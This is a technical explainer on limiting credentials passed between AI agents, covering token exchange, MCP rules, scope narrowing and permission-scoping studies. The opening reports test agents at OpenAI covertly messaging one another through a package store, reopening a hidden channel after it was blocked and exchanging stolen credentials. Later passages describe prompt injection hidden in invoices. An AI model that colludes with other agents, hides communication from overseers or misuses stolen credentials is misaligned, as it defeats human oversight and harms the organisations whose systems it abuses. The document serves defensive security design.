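Shared credentials caused trouble at OpenAI too. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for an internal store of software packages. From May, agents used it to leave notes for one another as files in the store, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs in early July, but on 8 July agents started a new message board, writing their messages as folder names in the store. They later used the board to exchange stolen Hugging Face credentials. Separate credentials would have made each note easier to trace, but preventing the notes would also have required limits on what each agent could write.

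Another credential identified a single server in a Hugging Face cluster. OpenAI reports that an agent could use it to read information about that server and the program running there, but the cluster rejected the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets. According to trackr.live, the intruder used the same kind of server identity elsewhere to request tokens belonging to other services. The cluster issued them, and they remained valid for 24 hours. At least one of those services had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster, and the intruder used that permission to take control of more servers. The new tokens gave the intruder more authority than it had before because the cluster did not limit them to what the server itself was allowed to do.

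## Issuing a new credential for the next system

To limit a credential to one system, the authorization server has to name that system in the token, and each system has to reject tokens meant for another. This is called audience restriction. Two internet standards support it. One lets a client name the system it wants a token for, and the other lets it exchange a token it already has for one that suits the next step.

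### What the receiving system checks

Many authorization servers issue JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of named fields and a digital signature. The issuer signs the fields with a private key, and any system that has the matching public key can tell whether someone has altered them. Suppose the assistant sends the finance agent a request with a JWT attached. Ordinary software around the finance agent's model then makes five checks:

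1. Issuer. The `iss` field must name an authorization server that the finance agent trusts.
2. Signature. The signature must match that issuer's public key. Otherwise anyone could write a token with Dana's name in it.
3. Audience. The `aud` field must name the finance agent. The mailbox token fails here, although the same authorization server issued it to the same assistant.
4. Expiry. The time in the `exp` field must not have passed. An optional `nbf` field sets a time before which the token is not yet valid.
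5. Scope. The `scope` field must cover the operation, in this case requesting a payment.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server returns error 401 for an invalid or expired token and error 403 for a valid token with too little scope. The 403 reply should list the scope that the operation needs so that the client can request it. Dissanayaka advises servers to repeat the checks on every call rather than rely on an earlier result.

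Some tokens are random strings with no readable fields, so the receiving system has to query the authorization server to find out what they represent. This step, called introspection, requires an extra network request, but the response can indicate that a token has been cancelled, which a signed token would not show.

The audience check also prevents a compromised receiver, such as the finance agent, from using its copy of the assistant's token at other systems. It does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the one system it was meant for.

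### Naming the system in the request

The authorization server can restrict a token's audience only if it knows where the client will use the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, points out that the requested scope often doesn't provide this information. A scope such as "channels:read" describes a kind of access but not where the client will use it. The standard adds a `resource` field to the token request, in which the client identifies the system it wants to reach, usually by web address.

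In one example, a user lets an application reach a calendar and an address book. The application requests a token for the calendar's URL and receives one with the scope "calendar". It then requests another for the address book, with the scope "contacts". Neither service receives a token that works at the other or can tell from the scope that the user has the other service.

A client may also list several systems in one request, but the resulting token would permit every requested scope at every listed system. With three scopes and three systems, the token would permit nine combinations, and each system that received it could use it at the other two. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one system per request.

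Requesting each token for the network address the assistant is actually contacting helps against fake servers. Suppose a fake mail server directs Dana's assistant to the company's genuine authorization server. The assistant requests a token for the fake server's address. The authorization server may refuse because it doesn't recognise the address. If it does issue a token, the real mail system will reject it. Where several companies share one accounting service, the address should also include the part that identifies the company, so that a token for one company's books doesn't work on another's.

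RFC 8707 only recommends that the authorization server restrict the token to the named system. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the protection exists only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". MCP clients must send the field naming the system even if the authorization server doesn't support it. If the authorization server ignores the field and issues a token without the right audience, an MCP server that follows the rules will reject the token, so the request fails safely.

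### Exchanging one token for another

Dana could log in and approve a new token at every handoff, but that would be tedious, and she might be away when the finance agent needs one. Token exchange avoids the extra logins. A program presents a token it already has and receives another for a different use. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which defines the method, gives the example of a server that receives a token with a request and exchanges it for one suited to calling a backend service.

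For the handoff to the finance agent, the assistant needs a token that shows what Dana has delegated. The mailbox token covers only mail, so it is a poor basis for a payment. Suppose that when Dana logged in, the authorization server also gave the assistant a delegation token listing everything she agreed to. Its audience is the authorization server itself, as in the standard's own examples, so the assistant can exchange it but cannot open any other system with it. The exchange then runs as follows:

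1. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server, for instance with its own identifier and secret, and asks for an exchange.
2. The request contains a subject token, which represents the person the request is for, and an actor token, which represents the program that will act. Here these are Dana's delegation token and a token identifying the assistant. The assistant also gives the audience it wants (the finance agent) and the scope (requesting a payment).
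3. The authorization server checks that both tokens are genuine and current. It can also check that Dana's token lists the assistant as a permitted actor.
4. It applies the company's policy on whether the assistant may have this scope at the finance agent. If it will not issue a token for that system, it should return the error `invalid_target`.
5. If everything is in order, it returns the new token with its lifetime. It must also state the scope if this differs from what the assistant requested.
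6. The assistant sends its payment request to the finance agent with the new token attached, and the finance agent makes the five checks.

The standard lets the operator decide whether the requesting program must identify itself at step 1. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals a token could exchange it for others.

The table shows the decoded fields of Dana's token and the new one, assuming the exchange takes place at 10:05. Real tokens store times as a count of seconds, and the scope names are invented.

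| Field | Dana's token (before) | New token (after) |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Company's authorization server | Company's authorization server |
| `aud` (audience) | Company's authorization server | Finance agent |
| `sub` (person) | Dana | Dana |
| `act` (actor) | None | Assistant |
| `may_act` (permitted actor) | Assistant | Finance agent |
| `scope` | `mail.read payment.request approval.record` | `payment.request` |
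| `exp` (expiry) | 10:30 | 10:10 |

The `sub` field stays the same because the work is still for Dana. The `act` field records that the assistant is doing the work. The `may_act` field identifies who may become the next actor. In the new token, that is the finance agent, so it can exchange the token again when it needs to reach the accounting system.

After that further exchange, the token for the accounting system would contain a chain of actors:

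```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "finance-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues allow the receiving system to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields; the earlier actors are included for information. If the company doesn't want payments that began with a certain assistant to reach the accounting system, the authorization server therefore has to enforce this when it issues the token. Checking that the listed history is true is a separate problem.

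The second exchange also needs a rule that permission to request a payment can be exchanged for permission to record an approval. The standard cannot supply this rule because each service defines what its own scopes mean. More broadly, *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a guide from the authorization software company Authlete, warns developers that the standard omits details that a secure exchange requires.

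### Delegation and impersonation

If the authorization server leaves out the `act` field, the new token is an impersonation token. Its audience, scope and lifetime can be the same, but the finance agent can't tell that someone other than Dana is making the request. In the standard's worked example, a request without an actor token can produce only an impersonation token. Even when the client sends an actor token, the authorization server decides whether the new token names the actor.

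Impersonation by token exchange is much safer than giving the agent Dana's password, because the server can limit the token to one system, a few minutes or a single use. The main loss is in the records. Suppose the company discovers that it has paid the €1,200 invoice twice and wants to know why. The logs could contain the following entries:

| Log | With delegation | With impersonation |
|---|---|---|
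| Finance agent | Assistant requested a payment for Dana | Dana requested a payment |
| Accounting system | Finance agent recorded an approval for Dana, after a request from the assistant | Dana recorded an approval |

With delegation, the investigator can see that software took both steps and can look for a fault in either agent. With impersonation, the log entries look as if Dana approved the invoice herself. The authorization server may have a record of the exchange, but someone would have to match it to the entries in the other logs. A JWT can also include an optional `client_id` field that identifies the program that requested the token, which would help if the receiving systems logged it.

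Delegation also lets a system treat the agent differently from the person. The accounting system could allow Dana to change a supplier's account number but refuse the same request when the `act` field names an agent. It couldn't apply this rule to an impersonation token, which doesn't show that an agent is acting for Dana.

### Why an MCP server needs a token of its own

An MCP server often stands between an agent and another service, so it both receives tokens and requests them. Suppose the company puts an MCP server in front of its accounting system. The finance agent sends the server a token whose audience is that server. To record the approval, the server has to call the accounting system, where that token is not valid, so it acts as a client and obtains a separate token.

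The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the server would instead forward the finance agent's token. If the accounting system accepted the same token, the finance agent could call it directly and bypass any request limits or checks on the MCP server. The accounting system's log might attribute the request to the wrong source. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through an MCP server that forwards tokens without checking them.

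The ban leaves open how the server should obtain its own token. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) complained that the June 2025 specification prohibited passthrough but offered no standard way to authenticate to the next service, so even official implementations could not follow the advice. Under the July 2026 version, the server may act as an OAuth client and use a token from the next service's authorization server. RFC 8693 is not among the standards on which that version bases its authorization rules.

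A developer can therefore obey the ban by giving the MCP server one powerful account in the accounting system. The server then passes no token through, but it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Token exchange avoids this because the new token can still identify Dana in its `sub` field, so the accounting system can apply her limit.

The server's double role also allows an attack on the user's consent. It starts from a server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its clients:

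1. Dana approves the MCP server's access to the outside service, whose authorization server stores a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the MCP server and sends Dana a link.
3. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the MCP server as Dana.

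Every token in this attack has the right audience, so restricting audiences would not prevent it. The specification instead requires such a server to get the user's consent for each new client before contacting the outside service.

### How MCP's rules changed

The earliest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no rules on tokens. Its *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The March revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) adopted OAuth 2.1, an updated draft of the OAuth framework. It allowed an MCP server to issue its own tokens and did not require clients to name the server they wanted a token for.

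Most of the current limits date from June 2025. According to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, the main change was that a dedicated authorization server took over logging users in and issuing tokens, leaving the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to check them. That version of the protocol also made the `resource` field mandatory for clients, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already explicitly banned passthrough.

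The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol let clients request further scopes as operations required them. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves to an unfamiliar authorization server, using a web address where the server can read a description of the client. The July 2026 version deprecated the older method, in which each client registered itself automatically.

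The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two further rules about the issuer, both from July 2026. First, if the authorization server's response identifies the issuer, the client must compare that issuer with the one it expected. This check addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets a client to send it a code or token from an honest one. Authorization servers are still only advised to identify themselves in the response, although the maintainers expect to make this mandatory. Second, clients must store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials with another.

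Developers have been slower to change than the specification. In September 2026, when the July version was still current, the identity company WorkOS (2026) reported that developers still commonly omitted the `resource` field and the audience check. The field had been mandatory for 15 months by then.

### Carrying one request's context between internal services

Inside the accounting system, a single approval may pass through several smaller services, such as one that checks the budget and another that updates the ledger. A new token exchange before each internal call would put a heavy load on the authorization server. The IETF, which publishes the RFCs, is developing another kind of token for this situation. *Transaction Tokens* (Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft dated July 2026, describes a token that carries the user's identity, the identity of the calling software and the details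 of the authorization through a whole chain of calls. With such a token, the ledger service can trace a change back to Dana's request, even though the call came from the budget service.

Transaction tokens meet the practice's first requirement only loosely, because several services have to accept the same token and it cannot be limited to one of them. They are for use inside one trust domain, so the bank would never receive one. A stolen token could still be used at several internal services, so each would need to verify which service is calling as well as read the token.

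*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension in which a transaction token service would replace the token each time a new agent took over the work. The replacement would have an updated `agentic_ctx` field, while `sub` and `act` would keep their original values. This is an individual proposal, and its May 2026 version was set to expire on 23 November 2026.

Keeping `act` fixed could cause confusion because, in Dana's case, it would still name the assistant after the finance agent had taken over. A service that followed RFC 8693, which treats the outermost `act` as the current actor, would then wrongly record the assistant as having approved the invoice. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, describes the wider problem that existing standards provide no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Until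 they do, a company that mixes ordinary access tokens with transaction tokens has to decide for itself which field its systems should read.

### When the new token is as broad as the old one

Token exchange issues a new credential, but not necessarily a narrower one. The standard mentions that the new token might have a smaller scope and suggests using scope to reduce the risk of abuse, but requires neither. In both worked examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one. In one of them, the old token has 50 seconds left when the server issues a new token that lasts an hour.

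Such an exchange still has some value if it changes the audience. If the authorization server copies all three of Dana's scopes into the finance agent's token, the agent cannot use that token to read her mail directly, because the mail system is not the token's audience.

The unneeded scope can become usable again at the next exchange. The finance agent could present the token to the authorization server and request one whose audience is the mail system. Because the old token includes `mail.read` and lists the finance agent in `may_act`, the server might well issue the new token. An intruder in control of the finance agent could then read Dana's mail, so audience restriction alone does not contain an overly broad token.

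RFC 8693 also does not require the new token's scope to fit within the old one's. An authorization server could follow the standard and issue a token with more authority than the one it received. The Hugging Face intruder gained privileges from a cluster that set no such limit. The operator has to add that limit and separately decide how much of the permitted scope the next step needs.

### When the old token stays valid

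Exchanging a token does not cancel it. Unless the original token was single-use, it keeps working until it expires or its issuer revokes it. This is often necessary, since the assistant may still have to exchange Dana's token for other parts of the job, but each handoff then adds a credential. When the finance agent sends the approval to the accounting system, the assistant still has the mailbox token and Dana's delegation token, the finance agent has the token it received and the one it just obtained, and all four may be valid.

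The token the assistant sent to the finance agent is the easiest of these to misuse. It remains valid until 10:10, so someone who copied it at 10:06 would have four minutes to request another payment. The finance agent can prevent this by accepting each payment token only once. The company could also make these tokens expire after one minute, as in another example in RFC 8693.

If Dana cancels her delegation at 10:07, the tokens issued from it do not automatically stop working. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave it to each implementation. An authorization server could record which token came from which and revoke them together. A receiving system that checks only the signature and expiry time would still accept a revoked token, so short lifetimes are still necessary. The server could also make each new token expire no later than the old one.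 In the standard's example, that rule would have reduced the new token's life from an hour to 50 seconds.

A stolen refresh token can give a thief longer and broader access than a stolen access token. In the calendar example from RFC 8707, the application receives an access token for the calendar and a refresh token that still covers both the calendar and the address book. A thief who copied only the calendar token could not read the contacts, but one who also had the refresh token and whatever secret the application uses to identify itself could obtain new tokens for both services.

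The assistant should therefore keep Dana's delegation token and send only the new token to the finance agent. An intruder in the finance agent then cannot use the broader delegation token, even though it is still valid. But an intruder in the assistant could exchange the delegation token for any token that the authorization server's policy allows the assistant to have.

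## Which permissions the next credential should carry

With token exchange, the operator must still decide what the new token permits. Checking that the new token stays within the authority behind the request is simple when both credentials use the same list of permissions. The check is much harder when the two lists have nothing in common, as when work moves from mail to accounting.

### Narrowing and the intersection rule

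A new credential is a narrowing of an old one if the old one already permits every request that the new one permits. If *P*(*c*) is the set of requests that credential *c* permits, the condition is:

*P*(new) ⊆ *P*(old)

A token that only allows reading Dana's mailbox is narrower than one that also allows deleting messages. An exact copy of a token also meets the definition of narrowing, so narrowing alone does not make a token fit its task.

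Comparing credentials one request at a time can miss a difference in how often an agent may make a request. A token for one approval of an invoice and a token for unlimited approvals of it permit the same request, but only the single-use token prevents a double payment. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents that read untrusted data, therefore requires the broader policy to allow every call and every sequence of calls that the narrower one allows.

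In Muruaga's model, the Agentic Principal Chain, each agent's scope is the overlap between the previous agent's scope and that of its own role. A scope *S* has four parts: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the pairs of actions it must not combine in one session (*X*). Two scopes combine as follows:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

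The last part is a union because it lists prohibitions, which must all survive. Infrastructure outside the model does the calculation.

Suppose that Dana's company describes permissions in the same terms everywhere, and that the finance agent receives the authority in the first column below.

| Part of the scope | Authority passed on for Dana | Finance agent's role | Result for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
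| Resources | Dana's mailbox, invoices up to €5,000 | Invoices up to €50,000, supplier records | Invoices up to €5,000 |
| Actions | Read, approve | Read, approve, edit | Read, approve |
| Data classes | General, financial | Financial, payroll | Financial |
| Forbidden pairs | Read and send outside the company | Edit and approve | Both pairs |

The finance agent cannot open the mailbox because its role does not include mail, and it cannot open supplier records because Dana's authority does not cover them. The scope keeps the ban on combining edits with approvals, although the ban has no effect for now because the agent cannot edit anything. Handing the work back to an agent with a broader role would not restore any permissions, because that agent would start from the reduced scope.

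The scope has no separate field for amounts, so the table includes the €5,000 limit in the resource description. Muruaga leaves it to other mechanisms to check the details of individual calls, such as the amount of a payment.

### Why the reachable damage cannot grow

The same model measures potential damage by the resources an agent can still affect. The company gives each resource a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard a change is to undo and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. Each agent also has a budget, with a ceiling and a running total of what the chain has spent. An agent can reach a resource only if its scope includes the resource and the remaining budget covers the score:

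reach(*i*) = { *r* in *R*(*i*) : score(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − spent(*i*) }

The theorem is that reach(*i*) ⊆ reach(*i* − 1), so no handoff can bring a new resource within reach. The proof has five steps:

1. An intersection cannot add a resource, so the next agent's scope contains no resource that the previous agent's scope lacked.
2. The next agent's ceiling is the same or lower.
3. The next agent inherits everything the chain has already spent, so its running total is the same or higher.
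4. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger, and any resource it can afford was affordable for the previous agent too.
5. Every resource within its reach was thus within the previous agent's reach. The argument repeats at each further handoff.

The proof fails if agents do not inherit spent budget. Suppose the assistant and the finance agent each have a ceiling of 0.7, and the assistant has spent 0.14. The assistant has 0.56 left, so it cannot reach a record that scores 0.6, even if its scope includes that record. If the finance agent started with nothing spent, it would have the full 0.7 and could reach the record. If it inherits the 0.14, it also has 0.56 left and cannot reach the record.

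The theorem assumes that the infrastructure is secure and that the scores stay the same along the chain. It allows the reachable set to stay the same size from one agent to the next, so Muruaga suggests tightening the limit by reducing the ceiling by 30% at each handoff. After four handoffs, only 24% of the original ceiling would remain, which might stop a long chain of agents from finishing legitimate work.

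### Mapping permissions between systems

The intersection rule works only if both scopes use the same terms. Dana's mail system might have the permissions `mail.search` and `mail.read`, while the accounting system has `invoice.read`, `approval.record` and `supplier.edit`. The intersection of these two sets is empty, so applying the rule literally would block every handoff from mail to accounting.

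Even a small job can cross from one permission system to another. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a design document and later passes code to another agent, which handles changes to a repository. The document store and the repository have separate permission systems, and a different agent works with each.

One solution is a mapping, in which the company decides which permission in one system corresponds to which in another. It might decide that permission to request payment of an invoice can become permission to record one approval of the same invoice. Such a rule gives "no wider than before" a definite meaning, but the rule itself can be wrong. If it turned permission to request payment into general write access to the accounting system, every exchange would follow the company's rules and still give the agent more authority than it had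 before.

Another solution is to list permissions for every system at the start, as Dana's delegation token did with `mail.read`, `payment.request` and `approval.record`. Each later token can then contain part of that list. But Muruaga's rule computes each agent's scope from the previous agent's, so the assistant would need approval rights just so that the finance agent could receive them. A misled assistant could then use those rights itself.

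The company can avoid this by separating the right to use a permission from the right to pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions each delegator in a chain may grant. The assistant could then start a job that ends in an approval but could not record the approval. Dana's delegation token can work this way if the authorization server has a policy of never issuing the assistant a token for the accounting system.

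### Three possible ceilings

The company still has to choose whether to limit the finance agent's token to the assistant's rights in the accounting system, Dana's rights or those of the finance role. Suppose the assistant has no rights there. Dana can approve invoices up to €5,000 and read her department's salary budget. The finance role can approve invoices up to €50,000 and add suppliers.

| Request to the accounting system | Limit: assistant's rights | Limit: Dana's rights | Limit: finance role's rights | Limit: Dana's and the role's together |
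|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve €1,200 | Blocked | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Approve €8,000 | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked |
| Approve €60,000 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the salary budget | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Add a supplier | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked |

The assistant's rights are too strict a limit here, because they block even the approval that Dana requested. They are a sensible limit when an agent shares its own work with a helper inside one system, for example by giving the helper some of the files the agent can already read.

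If the credential carries Dana's rights, the finance agent can't approve the €8,000 invoice, but it can read salaries, which have nothing to do with its job. If the credential carries the role's rights, the agent can't read the salary budget, but Dana can use it to get the €8,000 invoice approved, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, tests this last failure. An employee's assistant can search only a public directory, but it can delegate to a specialist agent that reads full records. The employee may see only the public fields and never asks for private data. Each record contains four unique markers, so the test can detect private fields in the assistant's final answer. The specialist's role always permits it to read the record, so that role doesn't protect the private fields. Among other factors, the test varies whether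 the employee's identity and scope are passed along in the handoff.

Using Dana's rights and the role's rights together avoids both errors. It also reduces the need for mapping. The accounting system already records what Dana may do there, so nobody has to derive her approval limit from her mail permissions. Ibrahim and Li recommend reusing existing rules in this way and having a system check each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited.

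Sometimes the authority comes from someone other than the requester. The company can still pay an €8,000 invoice if Dana's manager approves it, but the token should then name the manager and use the manager's limit. The finance agent shouldn't use its own role's permissions to exceed Dana's limit. Dana also has no rights at the bank, where the authority to pay belongs to the company.

The combined limit is still too high for a single job, because it would let the finance agent approve a €4,900 invoice that Dana never mentioned. The task therefore adds its own limit, and the token's maximum is the smallest of Dana's €5,000, the role's €50,000 and the task's €1,200.

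### Roles in Amazon's cloud

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program "assumes" a role by calling the AssumeRole operation, which returns temporary credentials. The role's policy sets the upper limit on what those credentials permit, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. The caller "temporarily gives up its original permissions", and AWS ignores the caller's own policies when it evaluates requests made with the new credentials.

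This prevents one kind of carry-over, since an agent that assumes an accounting role cannot use the new credentials to read mail. But the new role may have far more authority than the caller did. If Dana's accounting system worked the same way, the finance agent could assume a role with a €50,000 limit, and her €5,000 limit would no longer apply.

AWS explains on its security blog that a role's trust policy specifies who may assume the role and under which conditions. A session policy can reduce what the role permits for one set of temporary credentials, but it cannot add permissions. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area, and the caller supplies a session policy that allows listing, reading and writing. The credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow, so they cannot be used to delete files.

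The storage area can also have a policy, and if that policy explicitly forbids deletion, nobody can delete files there, whatever their role allows. In AWS, an explicit prohibition always overrides a permission. Muruaga's rule similarly keeps prohibitions in every combination.

The session policy is optional, and the caller supplies it. A finance agent that called AssumeRole itself could leave the policy out, by mistake or because of instructions hidden in an invoice. A safer design would have a service outside the model look up Dana's limit, call AssumeRole with a session policy that reflects it, and give the agent only the reduced credentials. AWS's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which one party obtains the credentials and passes them to the user who should have those permissions.

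### Stating the amount and the supplier

A session policy can contain detailed rules, but an ordinary OAuth scope is only a name. A scope such as `payments.write` doesn't specify an amount or a payee. The company could define a scope for every combination of payee and amount, but it would need a new one for almost every invoice. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes also omit the number of uses and when the task ends.

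The limits in a request can therefore be lost before any system checks them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, which a later system checks only for a valid token. Each system verifies something, but none enforces the original limit to one summary and one recipient. For Dana, "approve this €1,200 invoice" would become `payments.write`, and the accounting system would accept any approval that came with a valid token.

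Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, address this with Rich Authorization Requests. A client can send a structured field called `authorization_details` wherever it would otherwise send a scope. One of their examples is permission to transfer €45 to a particular merchant. The finance agent's request for Dana's invoice might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_approval",
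    "locations": ["https://accounting.example.com"],
    "actions": ["approve"],
    "identifier": "invoice-4471",
    "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "1200.00" },
    "supplier": "supplier-82"
  }
]
```

The standard supplies some common fields, such as `locations`, `actions` and `identifier`. Each system can define its own types and further fields, like the amount and supplier here. The request then goes through four steps:

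1. The authorization server rejects the request if it does not know the type, or if a field is unknown, missing or invalid.
2. It checks whether Dana's earlier authorization or the company's policy allows these details. If it needs her consent, it can show her the amount and the supplier.
3. It puts the approved details in the token, or provides them when the accounting system asks about the token.
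4. The accounting system compares the approval it receives with those details and refuses any other invoice, amount or supplier.

Clients have to group the details carefully, because each object grants every combination of the values it lists. An object with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, so a client that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two objects. Muruaga's scopes have the same weakness, since they list resources and actions separately. A task's declared purpose can therefore include a map of which actions apply to which resources.

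Rich Authorization Requests can express a narrow permission, but Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that no standard method can compare two arbitrary requests, because each system decides what its fields mean. If "write" includes "read" in one system, a later request for read access is narrower, but another system may treat the two as separate permissions. Comparing only the text could also mislead. If the accounting system treated a missing supplier field as "any supplier", deleting that field would make the request shorter but broader. Dana's company would have to write its own comparison rule for invoice approvals, specifying that permission to approve €1,200 to a named supplier is narrower than permission to approve €5,000 to anyone.

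Clients also need to know which types a system accepts. In the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) notes that the standard defines no machine-readable description of the types, so clients depend on separate agreements. The draft would let clients look up these descriptions and would standardise the error they receive when a request lacks necessary details.

### Who sets the limits for a task

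A precise credential can still authorise the wrong payment. The €1,200 and the supplier's account number both come from the invoice, which someone outside the company wrote. If an attacker had replaced the account number, a token built from the invoice would permit only the fraudulent payment. The limits on a token should therefore come from sources that an attacker cannot edit.

Dana's request doesn't specify all the permissions the next credential should carry. Surapani and colleagues observe that people give agents goals rather than limits that software can check. For example, "Pay this invoice" contains no amount, account number or expiry time. Muruaga requires whoever starts the session to declare the permitted resources and actions in advance, then checks that they fall within the existing scope. That declaration has to be broad if the assistant hasn't read the invoice yet. South identifies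 a general conflict between least privilege and setting a flexible agent's permissions in advance. If people are asked to approve each step instead, they may begin to approve requests by reflex.

*Trident* divides the decisions among an administrator, a language model and the company's trusted records. Its main example closely resembles Dana's case. A user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email, which contains an invoice and some other requests.

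1. Before the system goes into use, an administrator writes a root policy for all tasks. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file.
2. A model writes a tighter policy for this task, based on the user's request and the root policy. It allows one payment. The model finishes before the system reads the email and never sees the email's contents.
3. The payment rule has a blank for the account number. Once the agent has looked up the caterer, the system fills in the blank from the vendor's record. An account number in the email cannot fill it.
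4. No trusted record contains the amount, so the system accepts the figure in the email if it is within the cap. If the user had written "at most $2,500", the model could have lowered the cap to that sum.

For Dana's invoice, this approach would take the account number from the company's supplier records. It would not reliably set a €1,200 limit, because that figure appears only in the invoice. The company would have to accept any amount up to Dana's €5,000 limit, ask her to confirm the figure, or match the invoice to a purchase order.

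In *Trident*, the model can make the administrator's payment rule stricter but cannot relax it. Ordinary software checks that the root policy allows everything in the task policy, and a computer-checked proof shows that every call the agent carries out passes the root policy. The designers tested the system on 45 tasks that required an agent to act on untrusted material. Under attack, the system completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls outside the task's limits.

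Agents from several companies would need a longer series of limits. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's developer, its operator, a registry and the system that runs the agent each set a limit in turn. Signed credentials would carry these limits, so a later policy change could not grant a permission that an earlier stage had withheld.

### Letting a model choose the permissions

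Translating each request into permissions by hand would be slow, so several designs use a model. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes turning a person's instructions into structured permissions that people can review. A translation mistake can weaken every later check, because even a receiving system that works as intended will enforce the wrong limits.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how often such mistakes occur. Two models read descriptions of 100 office tasks at an invented company and chose which of 15 permissions each task needed. Their choices could be compared with labels giving the smallest necessary set for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, worked from six examples. Noyan trained the second model, the much smaller RoBERTa-large, on 500 other tasks labelled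 in the same way.

| Result on the 100 test tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unnecessary permission | 42% | 23% |
| At least one necessary permission missing | 11% | 21% |

A missing permission stops the task or triggers a request to a person, while an attacker can use an unnecessary one. Stricter settings reduced excess permissions but interrupted more tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should omit necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Newer models may do better, but Noyan notes that accuracy alone won't stop an attacker who can alter the task description from making the model grant too much.

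The same study shows why companies might accept some of these errors. Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight and compared each method with an agent that had all 15 permissions. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes permissions that the model wrongly removed, so it overstates the useful reduction. Even so, a role covers many tasks, most of which need only a few of its permissions.

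Fixed rules can make the riskiest choices instead of the model. When Noyan simulated using a fixed list of permitted cases for sending email outside the company, the share of tasks with a missing permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model further when translating a company's written policies. The model fills in a small template, and a program with fixed rules turns that into the final policy. Testing the finished policy is a weak substitute for such limits. In an earlier system that the paper cites, five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors that researchers deliberately inserted into correct policies.

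A main agent can also choose permissions for its helpers. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) includes a case study in which an agent had to decide whether satellite images and legal documents justified a boundary change. It delegated the images, the survey data and the legal text to three helpers. The trained model gave each helper fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. However, a successful prompt injection could affect the model that sets these limits.

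The damage from a badly chosen scope depends on the limits placed on that choice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which a model may select the initial scope but cryptography prevents later agents from expanding it. This protects the later handoffs but does not correct an initial scope that was too broad. If Dana's company used fixed rules to apply her limit and the finance role's limit before it issued the token, a mistaken model might still permit a €4,900 approval that she never requested, but it could not permit one for €8,000.

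## Checking how authority was passed along

Suppose the authorization server has applied Dana's limits correctly. The accounting system still sees only a request to approve €1,200 and the token attached to it. A thief may have copied the token, an agent with no part in Dana's job may have started the request, or an agent along the way may have gained more authority than Dana delegated. The accounting system therefore has three questions to answer:

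1. Does the sender rightly hold this token?
2. Who passed the authority on?
3. Did the authority stay the same or shrink at each step?

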